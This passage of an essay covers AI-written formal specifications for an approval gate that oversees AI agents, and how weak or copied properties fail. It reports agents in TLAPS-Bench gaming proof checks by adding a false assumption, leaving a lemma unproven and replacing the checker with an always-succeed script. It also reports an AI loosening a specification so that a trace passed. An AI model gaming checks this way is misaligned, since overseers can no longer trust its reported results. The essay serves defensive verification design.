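These benchmarks supply the properties. When the AI also chooses what to check, it may choose something too easy. Wayne made this objection in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, written in March 2026. One example comes from a project with rules for importing security data. An import is allowed if the policy accepts unsigned data (P) or the data is signed (Q), so the specification defines

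canImport = P ∨ Q.

It then checks that (¬P ∧ ¬Q) ⇒ ¬canImport and that Q ⇒ canImport. Both follow immediately from the definition, so checking them tests at most whether the author wrote the definition correctly.

Wayne found that AI-written properties usually detect only a forgotten condition or variable, and seldom detect timing errors. Claude also failed to write a good liveness or action property for one of Wayne's clients, even with explicit instructions. This would matter for the approval gate because its requirement is an action property. The simpler invariant P from the proof example would not detect a deployment after a revocation.

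Wayne warned that the article might be obsolete by June. Later results address part of it, since Specula's properties exposed many faults that depend on the order of events. But only 0.9% of the properties Specula wrote were liveness properties. It mostly checks for deadlocks instead, and checking for deadlocks would not reveal an agent that keeps working after a stop is issued.

### Properties copied from the code

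An AI can also write a strong property that describes the wrong behaviour. Specula cited code and comments as evidence for 87% of its invariants. For MongoDB, it replaced the textbook rule with a weaker one because the database can be configured to report data as committed before saving it to disk. This was correct, since MongoDB's developers had chosen that behaviour deliberately. But if a gate's programmers had let approvals stay in force after revocation by mistake, an AI could make the same inference and turn the mistake into a rule. An earlier post in Wayne's newsletter, Computer Things, describes an AI that often responded to a race condition by proposing that the specification permit it.

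Properties taken from code can still expose errors, because programmers are often inconsistent. In SONiC, an operating system for network switches, one module notified other components when it set up a group but not when it removed one. Specula inferred from the setup code that removal should send notifications too and found the bug.

The danger is greatest when an AI rewrites the whole specification after each change. The specification then cannot fall out of date, but it also stops being an independent standard. Suppose a programmer makes a gate faster by having it read a stored copy of the approvals. An AI could add the copy to the specification and keep the requirement that every deployment have an approval in force. TLC would then find a run in which the gate allows a deployment because the approval's revocation has not yet reached the copy. If the AI also changes the requirement to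 "the copy shows an approval in force", the check passes and the fault reaches production. Teams should let AI update the description of the code freely, but people should decide on any change to a requirement.

### Testing the remedies

Deliberately broken specifications, like those OpenClaw describes, are a good test for weak properties, but only if they include timing errors as well as missing conditions. If a team removes the grant condition from the gate's Execute step, the weak invariant P fails, which makes it look useful. If the team instead splits Execute into Check and Commit, P still holds, and the team learns that P cannot detect a late revocation.

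*Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) does something similar with code that reserves stock. A faulty version checked the stock and reduced it in separate steps. The test paused two callers between those steps and passed only if the stock fell to −1. Other tests had to cover successful reservations, because a method that refused every reservation would also keep the stock from going negative.

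Testing broken versions cannot reveal that a requirement is wrong. If everyone believes that an approval should last a day when the owner meant an hour, every version will contain the same mistake. Only someone who knows what the owner wants can find that mistake, so human review is essential. The review is manageable because requirements are short. The approval gate's requirement fits on one line, while the proofs behind it might run to thousands. A reviewer who can't read TLA+ could instead judge whether example runs should be allowed, although this depends on someone choosing examples that expose mistakes.

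Validation against real runs mainly detects specifications that leave out something the code does. It doesn't detect faithful copies of faulty code, and an AI can satisfy it by making the specification too permissive. This happened when Specula worked on Kudu, a data-storage system. To make a recorded run fit, the AI changed the specification to let a server overwrite the end of its log unconditionally. The run then passed, but model checking found that a delayed message could now erase committed data in the specification, which the real code prevents. Specula caught the mistake because it also checked a property that the change violated. Validation and model checking can correct each other this way only if the properties are sound.

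### When the author resembles the agent

A company may use the same AI model to write a gate's specification and to power the agent behind the gate. The simplest risk is a shared blind spot. Eisele warns that when one agent writes the code, the specification and the theorem, the same misunderstanding can appear in all three. If the model overlooks a way to deploy without going through the gate when it writes the specification, it may overlook it again when it reviews the tests, and later come across it by accident while working as the agent.

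Using another company's model helps less than one might hope, because SIGOPS found the same habit of reciting textbook protocols in Claude, GPT, Gemini and several Chinese models. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that copies of one model usually fail together. This is a reason to use different models, but it doesn't show that different models fail independently.

A more serious risk is that the AI makes a check pass without doing the work. Cheng and colleagues saw this in TLAPS-Bench, where one agent added a false assumption, from which anything follows. Another relied on a lemma whose proof it had left out. A third replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The agents had been given a passing result as their goal, so this behavior did not require any aim of escaping oversight.

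The benchmark's safeguards stopped all three, and a team could use the same ones for a gate. The agent cannot edit the specification or the properties. Every lemma that a proof uses needs its own proof. The final check runs in a fresh environment with unmodified tools and takes only the proof from the agent. Under these conditions, a proof is equally good no matter who wrote it, so even an untrusted model can do most of the work.

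But these safeguards start from an accepted specification, and an AI that writes the specification decides what to leave out. If it omits a second set of credentials, a correct proof will not reveal them. People need to settle the requirements and environment assumptions, and choose some of the broken versions, without relying on the AI that the protocol will gate. They should also collect the logs for trace validation where the agent cannot alter them.

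Teams also have to trust the model checker. Konnov (2026) reports in *Who checks the model checkers?* that AI-assisted alternatives to TLC are multiplying, and that in early 2026 developers were still finding serious bugs in both TLC and Apalache, another TLA+ checker. Konnov's project, FuzzTLA, generates specifications, runs both checkers on them and looks for disagreements. Running two checkers on a small gate takes little effort, and a person can also check the 14 states of the first approval gate.
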